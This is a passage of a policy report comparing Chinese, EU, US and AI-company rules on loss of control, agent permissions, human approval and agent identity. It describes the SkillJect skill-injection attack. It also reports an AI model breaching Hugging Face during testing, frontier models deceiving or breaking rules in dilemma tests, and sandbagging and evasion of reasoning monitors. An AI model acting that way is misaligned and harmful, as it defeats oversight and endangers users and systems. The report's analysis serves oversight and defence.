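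This threshold triggers a longer list of measures. Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble, including suspicious behaviour by the models. It also plans systematic alignment assessments and ambitious security research. An outside reviewer must examine the risk report if it covers a model over the threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The policy requires Anthropic to delay development only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model.

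On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that in a document dated one day earlier, the company judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, but they leave it unclear whether any existing model meets the threshold for the purpose of compulsory outside review.

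OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, and OpenAI must then strengthen its security. At the Critical level, the model fully automates AI research, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Decoder reported that autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a test) are only "research categories", for which OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests.

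The *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for loss of control:

- Tier 1 models reliably complete complex tasks but not at an expert's level, and deceive people only in narrow situations with heavy prompting.
- Tier 2 models have roughly the impact of a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of their written reasoning.
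- Tier 3 models outperform the best experts on most complex projects, work alone for long periods, and are stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably rule out an escape from human control.

OpenAI does not deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but it describes these tiers as exploratory except for self-improvement. A Tier 3 model is one that monitoring can't reliably catch, so a clean monitoring record could come from a harmless model or a very dangerous one. OpenAI partly addresses this ambiguity by sometimes treating a model as over a threshold when it can't rule out that it is.

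The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, has two thresholds for AI research. A model crosses the first if its use has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and the second if it could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a roughly comparable cost. If a model crosses either threshold, staff must show in a safety case review that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level before launching the model externally or deploying it at large scale internally. DeepMind has also proposed levels for "instrumental reasoning", based on whether a model understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. Its proposed first response is to monitor the model's reasoning automatically, which works only while that reasoning remains readable and honest.

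### Comparison with the Chinese definition

TC260's entry on models that depart from expected behaviour is the nearest Chinese counterpart to these definitions.

| | China's Framework 3.0 | EU code | SB 53 | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model or deployed system | Both, with separate lists for models and agents | Model, with attention to likely software and uses | Model | Mostly the model, though Anthropic's misalignment threshold includes access and reliance |
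| Ability or behaviour | Mainly behaviour | Both, but risk tiers must use ability | Behaviour | Mainly ability |
| Severity required | None for behaviour that departs from expectation | Systemic, with no fixed figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Similar figures at OpenAI, global catastrophe at Anthropic |
| Who decides | The company, with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators | The company, which must justify itself to the AI Office | The company, subject to enforcement by the state attorney general | Company leaders, sometimes with outside review |

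The student whose agent wiped a work computer illustrates the practical effect of the first row. Under Framework 3.0, an assessor can look at the model, the agent's access and the student's settings together. Under the EU code, the main question is whether the model's developer foresaw and reduced such a risk, and wiping one computer is too small a harm to count as systemic. The Western approach covers fewer people and is easier to supervise, but most accidents will involve decisions by someone other than the model's developer.

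Whether a rule is triggered by ability or by behaviour matters more. A rule about behaviour applies once an agent has done something wrong, in a test or in real use. A capability threshold can require protection before that happens, which is a great advantage if the first failure might be very serious, but the developer has to measure the ability correctly. In the summer of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Constantin reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company has since made monitoring compulsory when it trains its more capable models by reinforcement learning, which uses about 20% more computing power. A rule that required monitoring for any agent with network access would not have depended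 on OpenAI's estimate of the model's ability.

The frameworks set different thresholds for severity partly because they serve different purposes. SB 53 needs a high bar because it imposes legal duties, whereas TC260 can include a harmless refusal to shut down because its framework carries no penalties. The EU code falls between them, since its definition of loss of control has no minimum harm but its chapter applies only to systemic risks. An hour's loss of control could matter under the code if it involved a frontier model and revealed a large-scale danger, but probably not if it involved a small model.

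The four columns differ least on who decides. In every case the company makes the first assessment, and often the only detailed one. Even the Chinese spot checks will rely heavily on the company's own account until there are agreed tests. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision. The board and a separate trust must approve the risk report if the company relies heavily on the argument that its rivals are just as dangerous.

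### Catastrophe and orderly deployment

People often say that Western governments and companies worry about catastrophe while China worries about orderly deployment, and a good deal of evidence supports this. SB 53 measures harm in deaths and billions of dollars, and Anthropic reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. TC260's four agent risks (identity and permissions, planning, tools, and memory) are mostly problems for companies deploying agents. Its grading can also give a very capable experimental model a low grade because nobody uses it yet.

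Framework 3.0 also covers AI that escapes human control altogether. It covers models that improve themselves too, as do the research thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. The Western documents also cover ordinary failures. The EU code's list of propensities includes unreliable performance and poor coordination with other AI systems, and its examples of safeguards include ways to identify agents and monitor incidents.

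The comparison also depends on which documents people choose. The safety chapter of the EU code is for a handful of frontier developers, while Framework 3.0 is for the whole AI economy, which helps explain why the first concentrates on extreme risks and the second on deployment. The AI Act has separate rules for AI in hiring, education and critical infrastructure, and these are much closer to the Chinese concern with orderly use. Comparing those rules with TC260's passage on self-improvement could suggest that Europe is the side more concerned with orderly deployment.

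Chinese and Western approaches are even harder to tell apart by their political language. In OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. TC260's principle that AI must remain under human control at all times is fairly similar, although TC260 is a state committee and OpenAI is a private American company.

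The common claim describes the two sides' obligations more accurately than their fears. The strongest commitments in Western rules are tied to a model's capabilities and to very large harms. Chinese rules focus more on where a system is used and what it is permitted to do, and Framework 3.0 sets no capability level at which a developer must stop. Chinese officials may be just as worried about highly capable models, but they have not yet set a comparable threshold.

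### Can companies set their own limits?

The main objection to company frameworks is that the developer writes the threshold, decides whether it has crossed it and can rewrite it afterwards. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The first version had a threshold for autonomous replication, which is close to the popular idea of an AI that escapes. In October 2024 the company changed this threshold to a "checkpoint", which prompted more testing but no longer raised safety standards automatically. It did so because it had concluded that such abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not need stronger safeguards.

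Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Until then, it had committed to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It now separates the plans it expects to carry out alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. This may be true, but any company in a race could make the same argument, which is strongest when a pause would matter most.

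The old thresholds were also hard to apply. Two weeks before the February rewrite, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research, but that confidently ruling this out required judgments "more subjective than we would like". In July it revised the newer threshold on AI progress so that a steady or slowing overall pace would not meet it, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Four months later it announced that it had met the revised threshold, so the change did not let it avoid that finding.

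Outsiders have found it hard to check such decisions. METR, an independent evaluator with extensive access to private data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

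OpenAI's record also supports both sides. It paused work on a model called Astra after finding that it might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability, which suggests that thresholds can restrain a company. It then said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, though the company says the team remains. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, had already called the 2025 version better than its predecessor but "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks", partly because it did not specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

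Defenders can reply that the frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. Under SB 53, large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they break their published frameworks, and they must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. Signatories of the EU code must give the AI Office an unredacted framework and record how and why they change it. They must also reassess the framework at least once a year after a model goes on the market, and publish a summary of it where necessary to deal with systemic risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can demand information, obtain access to models or order recalls under the AI Act.

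These rules make it riskier for a company to ignore its framework or change it quietly, but they do much less to stop it from setting a threshold too high in the first place. The EU code does more about this than California's rules, because it requires measurable tiers, a safety margin and methods that are at least state of the art, and the AI Office can question a weak justification. California mostly requires companies to follow the frameworks they have written.

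That gives companies a reason to keep their legal promises modest. OpenAI describes the *Frontier Governance Framework* as meeting "baseline legal requirements" and puts practices that go further in the *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents and calls its scaling policy voluntary. A Californian official trying to enforce OpenAI's limits on loss of control would therefore start with the three tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, though OpenAI says most of them may still "evolve substantially".

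## Permission rules for agents in China, the United States and Europe

Developers use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. A company that installs an agent must also decide which actions the agent may take alone, which need somebody's approval, and which it may never take. China has a government policy on these questions and a growing number of technical documents under it. In the West, the answers are spread across the AI Act, cybersecurity guidance and AI companies' own documents.

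### Three classes of decision

The Implementation Opinions of May 2026 list "execution" among the abilities that define an agent, and this ability makes permissions necessary. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official attributed the risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and behavioural loss of control to agents' high autonomy and elevated permissions.

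Item 6 of the Opinions, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) translates in full, divides decisions into three classes:

- decisions that only the user may make
- decisions that the agent may make once the user has authorised them
- decisions that the agent may make by itself

Each class needs clear boundaries and a list of its permissions. Users keep the right to know what the agent does on its own and have the final say over it. The agent may not go beyond what they have authorised.

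The Opinions don't assign specific actions to these classes. Geopolitechs lists some of the questions this leaves for product teams, such as whether an agent may place an order, make a payment, delete files, email customers or approve a loan.

The user's final say is also hard to guarantee when an agent acts alone, because the user can only set rules beforehand or reverse the result afterwards. Reversal works for a calendar entry or a file in the recycle bin, but not for a bank transfer that has already gone to a fraudster. Actions that nobody can undo therefore don't belong in the third class if the user is to keep the final say, and most of the technical documents roughly follow this principle.

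Permissions matter a lot in Chinese thinking about loss of control. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts find American scenarios of runaway agents unrealistic because the scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions. These experts argue that in practice people can impose computing quotas, credit ceilings, access limits and a shutdown switch. This argument works well for most office software, because an agent without access to a bank account can't empty it, whatever its goals are.

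But the argument depends on the limits working. Access controls are software, so a model that is good at finding software flaws may find one in them. Framework 3.0 already lists such behaviour as a risk. As a backup, the Opinions call for built-in rules and behavioural guardrails, and for tools that can detect, block and reverse an agent's improper actions.

### Filing, testing and recalls

How closely the Chinese state supervises an agent depends on the field it is used in. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the cyberspace authorities and the sector's own regulator decide which uses to allow, and they can require filing, testing and product recalls. Filing means registering a product with the regulator, and for China's public chatbots it has worked much like a licence. In lower-risk fields (the Opinions give daily entertainment and office work as examples), the state relies on self-assessment,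 reports from companies, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

Under this division, an office agent gets the lighter treatment even if it holds the company's bank login, while a hospital agent that only looks up opening hours could face the heavier one. The Opinions also mention "potential impacts" alongside the field of use, so a regulator could correct this mismatch.

Nobody can recall an open-source agent from the computers of people who downloaded it, whereas the maker of a phone assistant can withdraw a faulty version from every handset.

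Since May, filing has spread toward consumer products. Sun Mingyuan (2026), in *十条举措让智能体更“能干”*, reports that Beijing's new measures on agents call for exploring tiered supervision, and that phone assistants from Xiaomi, Samsung and Doubao have already completed filing. In November MIIT announced stricter management of network access for devices with agents, according to 中国网 (2026), and People's Daily Online (2026) reported that agents preinstalled on phones would soon have to be "licensed to work". Zhao Jingwu (2026), in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*, explains that the new national informatisation plan also calls for better assessment and filing of agents. Zhao adds that the technology, business models and division of labour in the industry have not settled, which makes it difficult to write filing rules that will last.

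The self-regulation also has a text, a pact on agents that CAICT and companies including Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei and Xiaomi published on 4 November. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) presents the pact as a way of carrying out the Opinions. The 20 founding signatories promise to accept supervision by industry bodies and the public. According to Cui Shuang's *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026), one of the pact's eight measures covers risk assessment, monitoring, control of behaviour and an automatic cut-off when an agent acts abnormally. Cui also quotes a cybersecurity executive at Siemens who wants the degree of human supervision to depend on the risk of the task, which is closer to item 6 than to the division by sector.

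### OpenClaw and the guides it prompted

OpenClaw, which Chinese users call the "lobster", made these questions urgent. The agent takes instructions through chat apps such as WeChat, DingTalk and Feishu, and users can extend it with plug-ins called skills. Chinese cloud companies soon offered versions that customers could install with one click. Xinhua cites a survey in which the share of Chinese companies using AI agents rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026.

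OpenClaw is close to the worst case for permissions because it has access to the whole computer and also takes in messages from several outside channels. AIIA, whose members include many of the companies selling such services, warns that an agent's authority tends to expand from reading to acting when nobody has set clear limits. It also warns that a misunderstood request can lead to an irreversible deletion or transfer.

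Skills make this worse, because a user who agrees to install one has little idea what it will do. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes an attack called SkillJect, which hides malicious code in a skill's helper scripts and adds an innocent-looking instruction to its documentation to trigger the code. The attack succeeded 95% of the time across four models, compared with 11% for crude injected commands. The researchers tested it on coding agents, but it could plausibly work on any agent that runs other people's scripts.

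AIIA published its guide to OpenClaw-type agents on 10 April, according to gmt8press' *"OpenClaw Class Intelligent Agent Deployment Risk Management Guide" officially released* (2026). The guide advises suppliers to disable high-risk tools by default. The organisation using the agent should list its high-risk operations, name a person responsible for each level of risk and set an expiry date for each authorisation. It should also review permissions every month or quarter and remove unused plug-ins. A person should confirm any transfer of funds, any change to or deletion of important files and key settings, and any release of sensitive data.

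TC260's 90-page research report on agents, which AI Safety in China covered in April, divides an agent into perception, planning, memory and action and identifies 11 security threats, each with countermeasures. Most of the threats are everyday operational problems, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to the next. The countermeasures include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, so the committee was at least partly considering loss of control. TC260 also proposes eight new standards, six of which it wants to prioritise over the next one to two years. A general security framework for agents is first on the list, and others cover testing, connections between agents, cooperation among several agents, and the security classification of agent applications.

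The second document began as a response to OpenClaw and became more general. MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* describes the draft as a guide to deploying and using open-source agents like OpenClaw. The consultation ran from 31 March to 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert. The final version of 1 July covers "intelligent agents" in general, which is sensible because a guide tied to one product would have become outdated as quickly as the product.

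The final guide says organisations should assess an agent's security before using it, harden the system before deployment, keep strict control over permissions throughout, and securely erase all data when they retire the agent, according to MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026). The guide is not binding, but USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* links it to China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and that link gives it some practical weight. A company that left an agent with unlimited access and then lost customer data would have trouble arguing that it had taken proper care.

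### Payments and permanent deletion

The association standard T/SIA 065-2025 is stricter than any of these guides. It applies to agents that device or app makers supply on phones, computers and wearables and that work with other companies' apps. Such an agent should never act for the user in matters of property or personal safety. An appendix from the China Software Industry Association gives examples:

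- closing an account, changing its password or granting a third party access to it
- trading shares, funds or futures, or taking out loans
- paying, transferring money or sending the cash gifts known as red envelopes
- accepting agreements, giving consent or signing electronically
- resetting a device, emptying the recycle bin or permanently deleting data
- unlocking doors, safes or vehicles

A second appendix lists sensitive actions that the agent may take if it shows a reminder and lets the user stop it at any time. They include sending emails and messages, reading contacts or location data, and placing an order without paying for it. Other actions fall under general duties to use the fewest permissions necessary and to ask again before extending the task. This scheme is fairly close to the three classes in item 6, although the association published its standard seven months before the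 Opinions.

The entry on consent addresses the risk that an agent that can operate the screen will click the button that approves its own request. That click is a breach if the agent is not allowed to consent on the user's behalf.

The ban on payments looks less likely to last. The Opinions call for research into "compliant payments" between agents, so the government evidently expects agents to handle money. Most of the standard's drafters are universities and regional software associations, and none is a large phone maker or payment company. This may explain why they were willing to ban a feature the industry wants to sell.

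### The planned mandatory standard

The mandatory standard will have to settle the matter. The national standards agency, 国家标准委 (2026), put it on the drafting plan in a notice dated 27 June 2026, about a month before the press reported it. The notice allows 18 months, so the standard should be ready around the end of 2027. The agency has also ordered an English version, but no public draft had appeared by early December 2026. The standard is the first of 29 in the notice, which also covers heated tobacco, woodworking machines and electric wheelchairs. China therefore regulates agents partly through the same process it uses for other products that might hurt people.

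The proposal that SESEC saw in April covers phones, computers, wearables and cloud services, wherever an agent can use system or local tools. Its planned provisions cover identity, system permissions, tool use, logs, human intervention in high-risk operations, blocking abnormal behaviour and emergency shutdown. Yi reports that the drafters intend to turn broad red lines into requirements that a laboratory can test, and that regulators could then use them to decide which products may enter the market.

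"Human intervention" could still mean several things. A person will have to make each payment if the drafters follow T/SIA 065, but only confirm it if they follow AIIA. The difference matters a great deal to companies building shopping assistants, so it will probably be one of the most contested points once a draft is out.

A separate proposal on how agents process data would require checks whenever a running agent retrieves information, calls a tool or writes to its long-term memory. Each check would compare the step with what the user authorised. An agent allowed to read one customer's file could therefore not pass the whole conversation history to an outside tool. In high-impact settings, such as critical infrastructure and government bodies, two people would have to verify an operation where necessary. Checking while the agent runs is better than asking for permission once at installation,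 because an agent's plan can change during a task.

### Security levels and autonomy levels

Permission rules are easy to confuse with a separate Chinese guide to personal assistants, which Xinhua's website and CAICT published with other organisations on 10 June 2026. The guide has five levels, L1 to L5, and the names of the upper three translate roughly as "autonomous", "collaborative" and "self-governing". A reader who knows the levels used for self-driving cars would expect an L5 agent to have the most freedom.

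The levels grade how well an agent is protected. According to Xinhua, an L1 assistant meets basic compliance requirements, L2 adds auditing, L3 has protection throughout its life cycle, L4 can work securely with other agents and organisations, and L5 can withstand advanced and persistent attackers. The guide deals with human approval separately. In financial services, for example, a person must review every operation involving funds, apparently whatever the agent's level.

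*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, does grade freedom to act. Like the Chinese guide, it has five levels, but they describe the user's role, from operating the agent directly to only observing it. In this framework, autonomy is a design choice, separate from the agent's capabilities. An L5 rating under the Chinese guide therefore doesn't mean a company can stop supervising its agent. A bank could require an L5 assistant to ask before every transfer, which would be far less dangerous than running a badly protected L1 assistant with no supervision.

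### Western rules on authorisation and approval

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which does not apply yet, is the strictest Western rule on human control. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. They must also stay alert to "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the right competence, training and authority.

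High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The main duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for these listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The European duty could therefore start within weeks of the Chinese standard being finished.

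Article 14 of the EU AI Act regulates the system as a whole rather than classifying its actions. A company could comply while letting an agent act first and a supervisor reverse the result, provided the supervision is effective. The article requires prior approval mainly for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Chinese proposal on data processing also uses two human checks, but for a wider range of operations.

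The United States has no comparable federal rule. NIST published a concept paper for its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* in August 2025, with separate versions planned for single agents and for groups of agents. The overlays adapt NIST's existing catalogue of security controls, which includes least privilege (giving a user or program only the access its task requires) and dual authorisation (requiring two people to approve a sensitive command). In January 2026 CAISI asked the public how to secure agents, including how to limit and monitor their access. All of this is voluntary, but security teams already know these controls and can apply them to an agent much as they would to a new employee's account.

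The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is a joint guide by several countries' cyber agencies, including the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026). It sorts the risks of agents into privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. The privilege category closely matches the "identity and permissions" risk in Framework 3.0. Accountability has no counterpart among TC260's four agent risks, although Chinese guides cover it elsewhere. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says agents can automate repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks. This is a more cautious starting point than China's target of 70% adoption for smart devices and agents by 2027, reported in Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026).

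Companies have added their own rules. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) distinguishes access from authority, since a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what the agent is allowed to do there. Security teams therefore have to check on whose behalf the agent is acting and whether the task stays within permitted limits.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, concerns the model's own behaviour. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down, and it must let a task fail rather than get around a rule to finish it. Microsoft has not yet trained models on the draft and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

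Chinese research provides evidence that models need such a rule. Researchers from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, the company leading work on the mandatory standard, put ten frontier models in dilemmas where only a malicious action would complete the task. AI Safety in China reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour was above 65% in eight of the ten. Better reasoning didn't lower the rate, but shifted the models from strategic deception to openly breaking rules and justifying it. Because the dilemmas were designed to leave no honest option, the figures don't predict how often an ordinary office agent would misbehave. They do suggest that an agent will not reliably stop just because a permission system has refused its request.

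### Paying an invoice and deleting old files

Suppose the manager of a small firm asks an office agent to pay a supplier's invoice for €5,000 and delete project files more than five years old. The agent has access to the mailbox, the shared drive and the firm's online banking.

| Step | Chinese documents | Western documents |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice and fill in the payment form | The agent may do it with the user's consent and the fewest permissions necessary (T/SIA 065) | The agent may do it if its access covers the task (NIST) |
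| Send the money | A person must do it (T/SIA 065) or confirm it (AIIA) | EU payment law generally requires the payer's approval; a firm can choose to require two approvers (NIST) |
| Move the files to the recycle bin | The agent may do it if authorised, but a person should confirm if the files are important (AIIA) | The firm decides |
| Delete the files permanently | A person must do it (T/SIA 065) or confirm it (AIIA) | The firm decides |
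| Respond when the bank refuses the login | The agent stays within its authorisation (Implementation Opinions) | The agent gives up rather than work around the refusal (Microsoft's draft) |

The Chinese documents are more specific about which actions an agent may take. A developer can build T/SIA 065's list into a product as written, whereas under NIST's principle of least privilege, the firm has to decide what access an accounts agent needs. But the Chinese documents contradict each other on the two most important steps, so the developer has to choose between an agent that never makes payments and one that makes them after the user clicks to confirm.

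Very little of this binds the firm today. In China, office work falls in the lighter tier, and the association standard and the AIIA guide are both voluntary. The mandatory standard will cover agents offered to the public, so it would probably apply to a commercial office assistant but not necessarily to one that a company builds for its own staff. In Europe, paying invoices is not a high-risk use, so Article 14 would not apply even after December 2027. The strongest rule in the example comes from the EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015), which is not about AI. Banks must generally authenticate the payer of an online payment with at least two factors and tie the approval to the exact amount and payee, with exceptions for small sums, trusted payees and some corporate systems.

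If a fraudster has altered the account number on the invoice, the payment in this example can still satisfy every permission rule. The manager asked for it, the agent has access to the bank, and a person approves a transfer of the right amount to what looks like the right supplier. Only a comparison with the supplier's earlier account number would catch the fraud. A running check of the kind in the proposed data standard could make that comparison automatically, and probably more reliably than a manager in a hurry.

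Deletion has a similar problem. The old project files may include contracts or tax records that the firm has to keep, and the manager can't tell that from a prompt like "delete 2,314 files?" If the agent moves the files to a recycle bin for 30 days, the firm has time to notice any it must keep. This takes less work than careful approval, and it protects against the manager's mistakes as well as the agent's.

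### Approvals that nobody reads

Both the Chinese and Western rules rely on a person to review requests and decide whether to approve them. Many people accept website cookies without reading the notice, and they may treat an agent's requests the same way. If an agent asks 300 times a day and each request takes ten seconds, the user spends 50 minutes a day on requests that are mostly harmless. People learn to click "yes", and their approval then mainly protects the supplier, who can show that the user agreed.

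The documents on agents give this problem too little weight. T/SIA 065 tells developers to limit how often an agent notifies its user, which helps, but it presents the limit only as a way to avoid annoyance. The AI Act names automation bias but leaves the remedy to companies. Neither document provides a way to measure whether approval works.

Sorting actions into classes partly solves this problem if developers use it to make agents ask for approval less often. If only six of those 300 requests are for irreversible actions, the agent can handle the rest within fixed limits, and the manager can spend five minutes on each of the six and still save time. But the software that enforces permissions has to do the sorting, because a model that classifies its own actions may label risky ones routine in order to finish the task.

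A request also has to describe the specific action the agent would take. A manager who reads "Pay €5,000 to an account this supplier has never used before" has a reason to call and check, whereas "Allow the agent to continue?" gives them nothing to judge. The request should reach the manager through a channel that the agent can't operate, such as a separate device.

A second approver is justified for large payments and for systems such as power grids, but two people can be as careless as one, especially if each assumes that the other has checked. Companies can also have a second model screen requests. Sun reports that officials in Beijing favour something like this for security in general, and call it "using models to govern models". A screening model is not prone to boredom, but it may miss the same problems as the first model, and it can't make the final decision, which the Opinions reserve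 for the user.

The safest way to prevent the worst actions is to use controls that don't depend on a person's attention. A payment limit of €1,000 stops the transfer in the example whether or not anyone reads the screen. Likewise, an agent can't empty the recycle bin if its account lacks permission to do so. T/SIA 065's flat ban works the same way, which is the best argument for it despite the inconvenience. A firm that relies on approval can easily test whether reviewers are checking what they approve by adding a few false invoices to the queue each month and counting how many get through.

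## Agent identity and activity records in China, the United States and Europe

When a false invoice gets past both the payment limit and the reviewer, investigators need to know which agent sent the money and for whom. They also need a record from which they can reconstruct the agent's steps, because a verified identity doesn't show what its holder did. Traceability requires both, so even a detailed log doesn't help much if it attributes every action to an account that three employees and two agents share.

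Companies have long tracked employees' activity with named accounts and access logs, but this is harder with agents. An agent may call tools, other models and other agents throughout a task, as the engineer Wu Hequan told Cui, so the chain of interactions is longer than in a traditional internet session. Records of one request can be split among five companies, with none holding all of them. Agents also operate software much as people do, so a correct password doesn't show whether the account's owner or an agent entered it. In Lai Qichun and Huang Xin's *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026), Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer at MIIT, warns that identity-based trust may fail for this reason.

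### Registration and identity codes in China

China's main text on agent identity is the GB/Z 185-2026 series on agent interconnection, which the national standards agency presented on 26 June 2026. It has seven parts, though Ma counted eight in an early report. According to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, the agency's reasons for the series included weak traceability and identity management, agents isolated in "silos", and the high cost of innovation.

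Suppose a traveller asks the agent on their phone to book a train to Shanghai on Friday morning for no more than 600 yuan. A travel company sells tickets through an agent of its own. MIIT's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), the ministry's explanation of the series, implies roughly this sequence:

1. Both agents register in advance, presumably through the phone maker and the travel company. An identity registration service provider verifies each agent, opens an account for it, allocates a unique identity code and issues credentials.
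2. The travel company publishes a description of what its agent can do, and updates it when the service changes.
3. The phone agent uses a discovery service to find an agent that sells train tickets.
4. The two agents authenticate each other before they exchange anything else. Each then decides what to allow, based on the other's credentials.
5. They agree on a ticket, and the travel company's agent calls the reservation system, which counts as an external tool. The result goes back to the traveller.

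Anyone can copy an agent's code, so the agent uses credentials to prove its identity. These usually rely on a pair of cryptographic keys, one of which the agent keeps secret. The travel company's agent can send the phone agent a random number to sign with the secret key. An impostor that has copied only the code cannot produce a valid signature.

The registration provider can also suspend or revoke an agent's identity. If the phone maker discovers that its agent has started buying tickets nobody asked for, revocation could make other companies' agents refuse to deal with it, even before every phone has installed a fix. This would be useful, but it works only where the other side checks the register, and it would not prevent actions that don't need the other side's cooperation, such as deleting the traveller's photographs.

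MIIT says each code belongs to a single agent, but its explanation doesn't specify what counts as a single agent. Suppose a phone maker installs the same assistant on 20 million handsets. If all the copies share a code, it identifies the product but not which copy took a particular action, such as buying a ticket. Giving each copy its own code would make actions much easier to attribute, but the register would then list 20 million people's assistants individually, which would be much worse for privacy.

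Few codes have been issued so far. At a meeting in Beijing in July, the organisers issued the first batch of just over 2,000 to agents in key industries, according to Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). Cui reports that Ao Li, a vice-president of CAICT, said in November that connections between agents on different platforms were still in technical trials. The booking is therefore mostly a description of how the system should work.

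Companies don't have to follow the series for now, because it consists of guiding technical documents. But the standards agency plans to turn the part on the identity code into a mandatory national standard once pilot organisations have tested it. SESEC warns European companies that every agent operating in China may then need a Chinese-style identifier. Without one, a foreign travel company's agent could be unable to sell tickets in China.

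The agency has also promised standards on auditing agents and on trading between them, but has not said whether these will be mandatory. The auditing standards would fill a gap, since none of the seven parts is about monitoring or audit. *Agent Collaboration Protocols Architecture for Internet of Agents* (Chen, 2026), a related proposal from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, includes a separate protocol for monitoring, alongside protocols for registration, authentication, discovery, interaction and tool use.

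### TC260's draft on agent interaction

TC260's draft practice guide covers much of the same ground, with a focus on security. According to MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026), it recommends safeguards for exchanges between agents and between agents and tools, in areas including authentication, access control, secure communications, registration, discovery and tool calls. The risks it addresses include "cascading hallucinations", in which one agent invents something and the next treats it as fact. For example, if the travel company's agent invents a 9:15 train, the phone agent may book a hotel and a taxi to match.

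USITO's *TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines* (2026) describes the guidelines' intended readers as providers of agent services and of tools. Including tool providers is sensible because the operator of a reservation system, for example, may hold the most reliable record of what an agent bought.

The guide is apparently still a draft. The consultation closed on 12 August, according to Digital Policy Alert, and there was no sign of a final version by early December 2026. Like other practice guides, the final version would not be binding.

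Authentication does not stop agents from distorting a user's intent as they pass it on. CAICT, which has worked with more than twenty companies to release a security protocol for agents, lists this distortion as a separate challenge from spoofed identities and altered data. For example, a traveller's request for "Friday morning, and I may need to change it" can reach the travel company as "Friday, cheapest fare". The traveller then ends up with a non-refundable ticket for the 10 p.m. train, even though both agents are genuine and nobody has tampered with the message.

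### NIST's agent initiative and identity project

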